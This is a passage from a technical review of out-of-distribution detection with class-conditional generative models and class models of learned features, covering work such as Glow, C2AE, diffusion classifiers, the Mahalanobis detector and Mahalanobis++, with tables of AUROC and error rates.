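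A flexible model of the whole dataset could learn the gaps between classes without labels, so labels help more when the model fits the data poorly. *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?* (2022) shows that a conditional model acts as a mixture of several unconditional models built on the same network. Its advantage grows as the distribution within each class becomes simpler.

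Conditioning does not change which inputs are easy to model. A flow fitted only to photographs of cats can still favour a plain grey image, because such an image lies close to the average cat picture and has little variation. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain why a shared conditional model may also make little use of the label. Training minimizes

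−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

With ten equally common classes, ignoring the label entirely adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the description of each image. Describing a CIFAR-10 image takes roughly 10,000 bits, so training gains very little from learning the classes well. A basic version of Glow, with one Gaussian per class in the transformed space, classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension.

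Even when a classifier of this kind is accurate, an image's likelihood under the wrong class's model is not unusually low. With ten classes, a natural log-likelihood about 14 higher than each of the others is enough to give the correct class a probability of 0.99999. Image log-likelihoods run into the thousands and vary between images by far more than 14, so a threshold loose enough to accept ordinary variation within a class will also accept many members of other classes. This harms classification little, since the correct class still fits best, but each class model may only weakly exclude inputs from outside its class.

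Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes. The blends had much lower likelihoods than real digits on MNIST, but higher likelihoods than real photographs on CIFAR-10, where the model also classified them with high confidence. The variance explanation fits here too, since averaging two unrelated images halves their variance.

One attack starts from an image of another class and moves in small steps towards the image under attack, to find the closest point that still gets the wrong label and passes the likelihood threshold. It succeeded against every CIFAR-10 image and no MNIST image, probably because only the MNIST model gave a low likelihood to the region between classes.

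Even a near-perfect conditional model can still be vulnerable to such attacks. Fetaya and colleagues construct two high-dimensional classes and a model arbitrarily close to the true distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The model is wrong only inside a ball that contains very little of the probability. But in high dimensions almost all of the volume near a ball lies just outside its surface, and in their construction nearly half of all inputs lie there. An attacker can move any of these inputs a short distance into the ball, where the model assigns the wrong class and a higher likelihood than before.

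## Experiments with generative models of images, class by class

Experiments are needed to measure how often class models accept out-of-distribution inputs. The first experiments with deep networks used handwritten digits, which are simple enough for a separate model of each class to fit well. Later experiments used photographs, which are harder to model. On photographs, a generative model such as Glow can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones.

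### Digits mixed with other characters

Wang and colleagues' mixture was 24% MNIST digits and 76% out-of-distribution Omniglot characters, so a perfect detector could accept up to 24% of the images at zero risk. Their ordinary network's lowest risk was 6.1%, when 343 of the 5,644 images it accepted were Omniglot characters.

That percentage depends heavily on the mixture. The network accepted 343 characters, only 1.1% of the outsiders, and 5,301 digits, 53% of the digits in the mixture. If outsiders had made up 10% of the mixture and the network had accepted the same share of them, the risk would have been about 0.2%. The more basic problem is that no stricter threshold could have separated the accepted characters from the accepted digits, because all 5,644 images had a confidence of 1, to within rounding error.

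For the generative detector, Wang and colleagues trained either one GAN or one VAE per digit. They scored each image by its distance to the closest generated image. With both GANs and VAEs, the risk fell to zero as the threshold became stricter. One Omniglot character that the network had accepted with full confidence was about 10⁻² from the closest generated image, compared with about 10⁻³ for typical digits.

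On digits alone, the GANs classified 97.81% of test images correctly and the VAEs 98.35%, compared with 96.91% for nearest-neighbour classification. The ordinary network was more accurate than either, so it had lower risk when the system had to classify most inputs.

Wang and colleagues therefore used the generators to accept or reject images and the network to label the accepted ones. The combined system's risk was at or below that of the network alone at every level of coverage.

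The division also makes one weakness of the generators less harmful. A generator trained on one digit can sometimes draw another. For one handwritten 5, the closest match came from the generator for 8 among the GANs and the generator for 6 among the VAEs. Labeling this image by its closest generator would give the wrong answer. In the combined system, the network can still label it correctly, whichever generator matches it. But a generator that can draw shapes from outside its own class may also be able to draw an out-of-distribution input, and the combined system accepts such an input if any of the ten generators comes close enough.

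Wang and colleagues saw the same fault in newer GANs known for high image quality. They suggested using a better measure of similarity than pixel distance, but warned that with a neural network as the measure, the search could find images that score as similar without looking similar. They also suggested training the generators to favor image quality over variety.

Other misclassified digits fit the models poorly, which signaled a possible error. For example, neither the GANs nor the VAEs could reproduce one unusual 6, and both misclassified it. Its fit ranked 5.5% from the bottom for the GANs and 7.1% for the VAEs, so a threshold that rejected the worst-fitting 5% of digits would narrowly have accepted it.

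The study does not test a threshold fixed beforehand. Its risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every threshold on a mixture of digits and Omniglot characters, and finding where the risk reaches zero requires knowing which images are the Omniglot characters. A test of the full procedure would set the threshold on held-out digits, say to reject 5% of them, and then count the Omniglot characters that the detector accepts. Reaching zero risk at some threshold also doesn't show how many digits the detector rejects at that threshold.

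### Unrecognisable images and one VAE per digit

Schott and colleagues built their digit classifier, ABS (analysis by synthesis), mainly to resist adversarial examples. It classified 99.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, so using a separate model for each class need not reduce accuracy much on digits.

They also tested the classifier on inputs far from its training data. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 0.9. With both an ordinary network and one that Madry and others had trained to withstand attacks, this produced unrecognisable images that the network confidently labelled as a 1. ABS did not give high confidence to such images.

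This is because the constant η in its confidence formula makes the class probabilities nearly equal for an image far from everything the ten decoders can generate. But if one of the decoders can generate a shape that isn't a digit, that shape can still get high confidence. The penalty on unusual codes should make this less likely.

The noise test is weaker evidence than a test on real out-of-distribution images would be. It has no rejection threshold and doesn't measure how many images the model accepts. Schott and colleagues also acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, which may give it an unfair advantage against attacks. It could have the same advantage in the noise test.

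They partly addressed this worry by using many kinds of attack, including some that need no gradients and one designed for ABS. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the attacks needed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.3 to fool ABS on half of the test digits, compared with 1.4 for Madry's network and 1.1 for the ordinary one. However, the design worked poorly on photographs, with an accuracy of only 54% in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10.

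### Rebuilding an image under every label

Oza and Patel's C2AE handled photographs better, but it is less purely generative. An encoder and a classifier first learn the known classes. The encoder then stays fixed while a decoder learns to rebuild images from the encoder's features and a label, which adjusts the features through multipliers and offsets. When the label is wrong, the decoder learns to produce an image from a different class.

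Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, C2AE is trained to reconstruct known images with large errors when they are given wrong labels. Its OOD score is the smallest error over all the labels.

Oza and Patel usually treated some classes of a dataset as known and the rest as outsiders, so the outsiders shared the general style of the known images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random trials. OSRCI, the strongest of the earlier methods they compared, trains a classifier with an extra class of GAN-generated images that resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

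| Known classes | Unknown classes | Ordinary confidence | OSRCI | C2AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from MNIST | 4 from MNIST | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| 6 from SVHN | 4 from SVHN | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 4 from CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.895 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.937 |
| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | 180 from Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.586 | 0.748 |

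The improvement is small on digits, where there was little left to gain, and large on photographs. Oza and Patel took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper, so a luckier choice of classes might explain part of the difference. But it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.196 on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviations across trials were 0.029 for OSRCI and 0.008 for C2AE. The result is weak evidence about models trained on one class at a time, because C2AE's encoder and decoder both learn from all the classes.

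A test on photographs of faces compared versions of the method with and without wrong-label training. Twelve people were known, and the number of unknown people rose to 5,705. Performance was scored by the F-measure, which combines the share of correct identifications with the share of cases found. As the number of unknown people rose, the score fell rapidly without wrong-label training but stayed fairly stable with it. Some of the improvement may come from a better threshold, because the two versions also set their thresholds differently. The version without wrong-label training used 95% of the largest training error, which a single badly rebuilt image can determine, while the other used the errors under right and wrong labels.

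Fitting Pareto tails to those errors improved the results further. In their final version, Oza and Patel also set the assumed share of unknown inputs according to the number of unknown classes in the test, which nobody would know in deployment. But a fixed share of 50% did almost as well.

C2AE outputs the classifier's label but scores the input by the smallest reconstruction error under any label. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which adapts the method to recordings of places such as offices and metro stations, points out a problem with this. If the classifier labels a metro recording as "office", the decoder may still reconstruct it well under the label "metro", so C2AE accepts it and outputs "office". The adapted version checks only the error under the predicted label, so it should reject the recording. This turns a wrong answer into a false alarm,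 which is usually the less serious error. It also means that an input from an unknown class is accepted only if the decoder reconstructs it well under that one label.

### Separate training against joint training

The studies so far don't show whether separate class models detect out-of-distribution inputs better than a single model of all the classes. Matsunae, Saito and colleagues (2023) came closer to this comparison in *A Study on Out-of-Distribution Detection based on Generative Models*. They started from the noise-based likelihood ratio that Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and proposed training its two models separately for each class. They reasoned that one class has a simpler distribution than all the classes together and should be easier to learn.

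Matsunae (2020), in *生成モデルを活用した識別モデルの分布外データ検出手法に関する研究*, a thesis summary in Japanese, had already tested this idea with clothing pictures from FashionMNIST as the known data and MNIST digits as the outsiders. For each of the ten classes, Matsunae trained two RealNVP flows and computed the log-ratio

rₖ(x) = log p(x | k) − log p_noisy(x | k)

where p_noisy is the density under the flow trained on noisy images of class k. Because the ratios can have different scales in different classes, Matsunae standardised them with the mean mₖ and standard deviation sₖ of the class's own training images. With the sign reversed so that outsiders score higher, the OOD score is

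o(x) = minₖ [mₖ − rₖ(x)] / sₖ

The table gives the results over five splits of the data.

| Score | Flows trained | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, all classes together | 1 | 0.105 | 0.003 |
| Likelihood ratio, all classes together | 2 | 0.703 | 0.143 |
| Standardised likelihood ratio, one pair of flows per class | 20 | 0.839 | 0.090 |

Separate training did better on average, but the margin is uncertain. If we treat the five splits as independent, the difference of 0.136 between the two ratio methods is only about 1.8 standard errors. More importantly, separate training was not the only difference, because the better method also standardises the scores and uses ten times as many flows. A fairer test would compare this method with a single flow that takes the class label as an input, has a similar total size, and uses the same noise correction and standardisation.

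The experiment also doesn't test the plain likelihood under separate class models, so it is unclear whether separate training alone would have fixed the very low AUROC in the first row. There is some reason to doubt it, because *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports that GlowGMM, a class-conditional version of Glow, behaves similarly to ordinary Glow. However, GlowGMM shares one network between the classes, so this is not a direct test of separate training.

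Training a separate flow for each class can save time, but only if there is enough hardware to train them in parallel. Each class's flow had a tenth as many training images as the joint flow, so one pass through them took 67.9 seconds instead of 678.2. Training all ten one after another takes about as long as training the joint flow. Matsunae left larger numbers of classes, colour photographs and other kinds of generative model for later work.

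### A class-conditional flow for ImageNet

Training a separate flow for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take a lot of computation. Mackowiak and colleagues instead trained one flow that maps every image into a space where each class has its own Gaussian. Comparing the classes then takes a single pass through the network and the distances from the result to the 1,000 class centres. One pass takes about twice as much computation as ResNet-50, the ordinary classifier on which they based the design.

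Fetaya and colleagues had found that a flow trained only for likelihood does not learn to tell classes apart well. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore used a loss with two parts, one for modelling the images and one for separating the classes, with a weight β on the second. The flow only models images when β = 0 and only learns to classify when β = ∞.

The experiments used a typicality test on the likelihood summed over all classes to detect unusual images. Because the distribution of training likelihoods was skewed, the two thresholds were set so that each tail contained an equal share of the training images. Thresholds at equal distances from the mean gave similar results in practice.

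The flow was tested on ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. The accuracy in the table is for unaltered images.

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | AUROC, average of 15 alterations | AUROC, Gaussian noise | AUROC, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.59 | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.381 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 | 0.953 | 0.330 |
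| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 | 0.948 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 | 0.893 | 0.376 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 | 0.816 | 0.439 |
| ∞ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 | 0.395 | 0.409 |

For β = 1, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.679, but its 15 individual values average 0.756, which is the figure shown here. With that correction, average detection worsens steadily as the flow's classification accuracy improves. Mackowiak and colleagues preferred β = 2, where the flow's accuracy is 5.7 percentage points below ResNet-50's 77.4%.

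Images altered with noise or fog were easy to detect at β = 2, but those altered with snow or changes in brightness had AUROCs below 0.5 at every value of β. Because the test was two-sided, this means that these altered images tended to have more typical likelihoods than the originals.

The difference may arise partly because the flow relies on small parts of the image. For β up to 4, each of its final features before pooling responded mainly to a patch about 64 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that local detail may matter more for likelihood than larger structures do. That would help the flow detect noise, which changes fine detail everywhere, but not a new kind of object with familiar textures.

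Every altered photograph still shows a known class, so a detector should accept it under the usual definition, and a high AUROC here may be undesirable. In this experiment, a class-conditional flow classified ImageNet images with reasonable accuracy and detected some changes in appearance. The experiment didn't measure how well the flow detects new classes.

Mackowiak and colleagues also attacked the system by changing images to fool both the classifier and the typicality test. The altered images had lower contrast, which seemed to raise the likelihood enough to offset the drop caused by the other changes.

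### Diffusion classifiers

In 2017, Wang and colleagues knew of no generative model that could reliably capture images as complex as those in ImageNet. Diffusion models have since largely solved this problem. A diffusion classifier uses such a model to choose the label that gives the lowest denoising error.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested such classifiers on four image benchmarks. They also tested a class-conditioned language model on a fifth benchmark, which consists of online comments. In each benchmark, an ordinary classifier can do well in training by relying on a clue that later becomes misleading, such as the background behind a bird. The table gives accuracy on the test data where the clue fails. The middle column shows the best of four ordinary methods, three of which aim to reduce reliance on the clue.

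| Benchmark and difficult test data | Best ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds on unusual backgrounds | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA: the hardest group when judging hair colour | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW: later satellite images of the hardest region | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments: the hardest group of online comments | 58.1% | 61.4% |

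They propose that a generative model must account for the whole input, so it can't stop learning once it has found one convenient clue. On the comments, they tested whether any generative training would be enough. A model that learned to predict both the text and the label, but did not condition the text on the label, correctly classified only 35.4% of the hardest group. The class-conditional model correctly classified 61.4% of that group, but its accuracy on ordinary comments was lower, at 79.8% compared with about 90% for the other methods.

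These figures measure accuracy under shift, not rejection, since all the test inputs belong to known classes and the classifiers must label every one. The results don't automatically carry over to detection, because the choice of label depends on the differences between the class scores, while rejection depends on their overall level. For example, slides from a new hospital might fit both classes worse by about the same amount. The classifier would still choose the right label, but a threshold set on slides from the old hospitals could reject them all.

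Mackowiak and colleagues' flow-based generative classifier was no more robust than ResNet-50 on the altered ImageNet photographs. The flow and the diffusion models differ in both design and test data, so it is unclear which explains their different results.

Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the compute needed to run these classifiers, especially the diffusion-based ones, as "currently impractically high". The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes the same drawback. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise samples per class, one image takes 100,000 network passes.

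Rejection may need even more samples than classification. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) describes a procedure in which the network receives the same noisy image under every label. A noise sample that is hard to remove should raise the error for all the labels. Comparing the errors with each other cancels much of that increase, but comparing the smallest error with a fixed threshold does not.

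Common and rare classes may also need different thresholds. The 2026 survey describes work showing that diffusion classifiers do better on concepts that are common in their training data. A known but rare class could therefore have larger errors than a common one and cause more false alarms.

A few recent studies use diffusion models with class labels to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Atoki and colleagues applied one to printed patterns. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests both class-conditional and unconditional densities as scores, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. It also tests the diffusion loss as a score at several high noise levels and shows that the results depend on the level. A practitioner without out-of-distribution examples would have to choose the level using in-distribution data.

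But a detector can get good results without labels. Javid and colleagues' DUO, which uses none, had an average AUROC about 6 percentage points higher than the strongest detectors they compared it with, and it took much less computation.

Another way to reduce computation is to test each input against only one class. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), an ordinary classifier first predicts the label, and a diffusion model then estimates the likelihood under that label alone. Computation therefore doesn't grow with the number of classes. The diffusion model also works on the classifier's features instead of the pixels, so it has far less detail to model.

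## Experiments with class models of learned features

A class model of pixels has to account for everything in an image, including background and fine texture unrelated to the class. Those details can dominate the likelihood, which is why house numbers fit a model of photographs so well. A trained classifier discards much of this detail, so later work fitted class models to the classifier's features instead. This also leaves fewer numbers to model, since the last layer of a common residual network (ResNet) has 512 features and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

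Very simple class models can work on learned features. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, Glow's likelihood on pixels had an AUROC of 0.070 in Cai and Li's comparison. One Gaussian per class on ResNet features reached 0.939.

However, the detector can use only the information the encoder keeps. If an encoder learned to tell cats from trucks by fur and wheels alone, a bear could have nearly the same features as a cat and be accepted as in-distribution.

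### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, added Gaussian class models to a finished classifier without retraining it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class to get its mean μₖ.
2. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from the results for all the classes together.
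3. Score a test input by its squared distance to the closest class mean, o(x) = minₖ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ).
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this distance, x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ o(x)), and compute the score again. The hope is that familiar inputs respond more strongly.
5. Repeat the calculation at several layers of the network and add up the scores with a weight for each layer.

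Because all the classes share one covariance, the determinant term in the Gaussian likelihood is the same for each. The closest class is therefore always the one with the highest likelihood.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by expanding the squared distance. For equally common classes,

log p(k | x) = μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) − ½ μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ μₖ + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every class. This is a linear function of the features plus a constant, which is also the form of a classifier's last layer. The argument runs in one direction only, since Gaussian classes imply a linear last layer but a linear last layer does not imply Gaussian classes. The formula also shows what the classifier's probabilities leave out. The term −½ f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) is part of c(x), so it cancels when one class competes with another, but it stays in the distance.

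The table gives their results for a 34-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN as the outsiders.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| The same, with the pixel change | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| The same, with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| The same, with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

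The basic distance beat ordinary confidence but not ODIN. The full method beat ODIN on every pair of datasets tested. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and LSUN as the out-of-distribution data, it missed 9.1% of the LSUN images, compared with 54.4% for ODIN. These were the best results of their time, but Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 of the out-of-distribution inputs.

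Assigning each image to the class with the closest mean was about as accurate as using the original network. Adding a new class took little computation, since it required only computing that class's mean and updating the shared covariance. When half the classes of CIFAR-100 were added one at a time after training, this method classified images from the old and new classes together better than a classifier with a retrained last layer.

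### When the class means matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the explanation. When they trained a digit network with only two final features, the classes spread outwards from the origin like spokes, and a single shared ellipse fitted them badly. They therefore tried a detector with no class models, which fits one Gaussian to the features of all the training images and measures the distance to the overall mean. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.939, the same as that of the detector with ten class means.

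They then split the 512 feature directions by how much the training data vary along them. The nine directions with the most variation gave 94.1% classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, as good as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But the class-model distance detected house numbers better in those 503 directions, which the classifier hardly uses, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 in the first nine.

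A short calculation helps to explain this. The covariance Σ₀ of all the features together is the sum of the shared within-class covariance Σ and the covariance B of the class means:

Σ₀ = Σ + B

With K classes, the means can differ in at most K − 1 directions. If one rescales the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, the distances to a class mean and to the overall mean are identical in all remaining directions. With ten classes and 512 features, the two detectors can differ in only nine directions.

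The result is different when out-of-distribution inputs resemble the known classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran the same class-free detector on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain similar photographs of different things. The table shows the results of both studies.

| Known data and outsiders | One Gaussian for all classes | One mean per class |
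|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.838 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.529 | 0.749 |

Separate class means add nothing on house numbers, about 5 points on the second pair and 22 points on the third. The two studies use different networks, but each row uses the same encoder throughout, so these are among the cleanest measurements of what class models contribute. The results are consistent with the earlier point that separate class models help most with inputs that fall between classes.

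The class-free detector still benefits from labels because the encoder learned its features by training on classification. The comparison therefore shows how much separate class models help when the encoder has already been trained with labels.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues also asked why the detector did poorly on near-OOD inputs even with class means. They illustrated the problem by simulating two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension. The class means were −1 and +1 in the first dimension and zero in all the others. The OOD inputs had means of −3 and +3 in the first dimension, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, and were otherwise distributed the same way.

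A difference of eight standard deviations in one dimension adds 64 to the squared distance. The other 1,023 dimensions carry no information, but they add about 1,023 for every input, with a standard deviation of about 45. This random variation hides much of the difference. The AUROC was 0.831.

Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to the overall mean:

o(x) = minₖ oₖ(x) − o₀(x)

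Here o₀(x) uses the covariance Σ₀ of all the training features. In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative dimensions almost cancel, and the AUROC rises to 1.

This is a likelihood ratio whose background model is one broad Gaussian. Unlike a mixture of the class models, this background does not mask inputs that are far from every class. In the earlier one-dimensional example with classes N(0, 1) and N(6, 1), the background is N(3, 10), and the input x = 14 scores 64 − 12.1 = 51.9, far above the score of any ordinary class member.

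By the calculation above, however, the subtraction removes every direction in which the class means agree. The relative distance therefore cannot detect an out-of-distribution input that differs from the training data only in those directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that those directions held most of the evidence that images of house numbers were out-of-distribution.

Ren and colleagues tested the change on images, on DNA sequences from 10 known and 60 unknown classes of bacteria, and on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. The table gives the AUROCs. ViT is a vision transformer and BERT is a text model. Both learn general features from large datasets before they are given data from the known classes.

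| Known data and outsiders | Encoder | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ResNet trained on the known data | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pre-trained only | None | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, then trained on the known data | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CLINC requests | BERT, pre-trained only | None | 0.755 | 0.920 |
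| CLINC requests | BERT, then trained on the known data | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Bacterial DNA | Small network trained on the known data | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.690 |

For the two pre-trained encoders in the table, the subtraction helped a lot before they were trained on the known classes and hurt slightly afterward. In the study's six tests of pre-trained encoders after this training, it helped in three and hurt in three. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training removes most of the uninformative features, leaving little for the subtraction to cancel.

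The DNA results did not follow this pattern. The plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while classification accuracy kept improving. Someone without out-of-distribution examples would have no sign that the detector was getting worse. The relative distance instead improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

### Feature lengths

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a different fault in large image classifiers. Two vision transformers with similar accuracy on ImageNet could give very different detectors. NINCO is a collection of photographs checked to contain no ImageNet classes. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance missed 31.3% of these photographs with one encoder and 58.2% with another, SwinV2-B.

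The length of the feature vector caused this. With about a thousand features, the vectors in a Gaussian class should have nearly the same length, as in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions. SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied far more in length, within and between classes. The better encoder's lengths were roughly as expected for a Gaussian.

Short feature vectors get small distances even when the input is unfamiliar. In any direction where the class means are near zero, halving the features cuts the squared distance to a quarter. Images of a single colour activate the network weakly, so they have short feature vectors and the detector accepts them as in-distribution. Pixel models fail similarly on plain images, but through a different mechanism.

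Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, f(x) / ‖f(x)‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five out-of-distribution datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 for some of these classifiers. Encoders labeled "21k" were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes. CLIP was first trained to match images with captions, and EVA-02 is another large pre-trained model.

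| Encoder | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative | Normalised | Normalised and relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 58.8% | 46.3% | 43.0% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, 21k | 36.5% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 21.0% | 24.4% |
| SwinV2-B, 21k | 43.4% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 42.2% | 43.2% | 38.0% | 28.1% | 32.4% |
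| EVA-02 L | 27.0% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% |

Normalising the feature lengths improved 41 of the 44 detectors. Two of the three exceptions used encoders whose feature lengths were not a problem to begin with. Normalising also fixed the failures on synthetic images. With the CLIP encoder, the original distance had a miss rate of at least 10% on 14 of 17 kinds of noise or plain image, while the normalised distance stayed below 10% on all 17.

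With ResNet-50, the relative distance cut the miss rate on NINCO from 69.9% to 58.2% but raised the average over all five sets from 49.5% to 62.5%, as one would expect if it discards evidence against less similar outsiders. The number of features may matter. ResNet-50 has 2,048, but 1,000 class means can differ in only 999 directions, so more than half the directions cancel. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so only 25 directions have to cancel, and the relative distance did better than the original with this model.

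Later work keeps the class means but changes how the score is computed from them. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and reports a rise in average near-OOD AUROC from 0.688 to 0.798 with a small ResNet. *MahaVar* (2026) adds to the normalised distance a measure of how much an input's distances vary across the classes. This variation partly captures how sharply the closest class stands out from the others, which the smallest distance alone does not show.

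### Flexible models of each class

If features are not Gaussian, a more flexible class model might do better. Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested this with normalizing flows. They proved that a linear flow fitted by maximum likelihood is the same as a Gaussian. They then added ten non-linear blocks that initially change nothing, so training starts from the Gaussian detector and departs from it only where this fits the data better. All classes share the linear part, but each class has its own non-linear blocks at each layer of the network.

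With first-layer features of a CIFAR-100 network and Tiny ImageNet as the out-of-distribution data, the AUROC rose from 0.970 to 0.984. An ordinary flow that did not start from the Gaussian stayed at 0.970. The features' departures from a Gaussian therefore matter for detection, but a flow may need a good starting point to use them.

The full detector's gain is harder to measure because papers report different AUROCs for the original Mahalanobis detector. The table shows results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with settings chosen using adversarial examples instead of out-of-distribution inputs.

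| Outsiders | Mahalanobis, from Lee and colleagues | Mahalanobis, from Zisselman and Tamar | Class flows | Class flows with the pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.844 | 0.932 | 0.907 | 0.951 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.879 | 0.769 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| LSUN | 0.823 | 0.662 | 0.820 | 0.872 |

On LSUN, the flows with the pixel change score 21 points higher than Zisselman and Tamar's baseline, but only 5 points higher than the figure Lee and colleagues had published. The flows still score higher on all three sets, though the margin depends on the baseline used.

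The study also doesn't isolate the value of separate class models, because it never fits a single flow to all the classes. Its closest test gives each class its own covariance matrix, which sometimes performed worse than a shared one, especially on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images and a covariance matrix for 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. Ren and colleagues also tried a flow for each class on their CIFAR-100 features. This had an AUROC of 0.761 against CIFAR-10, only slightly above the Gaussians' 0.749. Adding a background flow raised it to 0.783, still below the 0.810 of the relative distance.

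Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, replaced the classifier's last layer with one small autoencoder per class. Each autoencoder rebuilds the features z at every location of the image, and the error dₖ = ‖z − rₖ(z)‖₁, the sum of absolute differences, determines the class probabilities:

p(k | z) = exp(−γdₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ)

The system averages these probabilities over all locations. The encoder and the autoencoders train together on an ordinary classification loss, which depends only on how the errors compare between classes.

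Training uses absolute rather than squared error because squared error can push features away from their own class's model. Suppose two classes have the single points 0 and 6 as their models. The squared distances from x to these points differ by 12x − 36, which keeps growing with x, so training pushes the features of the second class past 6. With absolute distances, the difference stays at 6 from x = 6 onwards, so moving features further does not increase it.

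Huang and colleagues had the same problem with feature length as Müller and Hein. Out-of-distribution inputs activated their features weakly, which made the reconstruction error small. They therefore score an input by dₖ / ‖z‖₁² for the predicted class, which corrects the error for length and also counts a short feature vector as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. Mahalanobis++ discards length. The better choice depends on the encoder, since Müller and Hein found that out-of-distribution inputs can also have longer features than in-distribution images.

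With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, the AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.895 for C2AE, which reconstructs pixels. With 20 Tiny ImageNet classes known and 180 unknown, it was 0.823, compared with 0.748 for C2AE. The 0.913 and 0.823 results were obtained by combining the reconstruction score with two others based on which features each class usually activates.

An ablation with CIFAR-10 as the known data gives average AUROCs over five sets of outsiders:

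| Last layer | One prediction from averaged features | Average of predictions at each location |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| One autoencoder per class | 0.947 | 0.974 |

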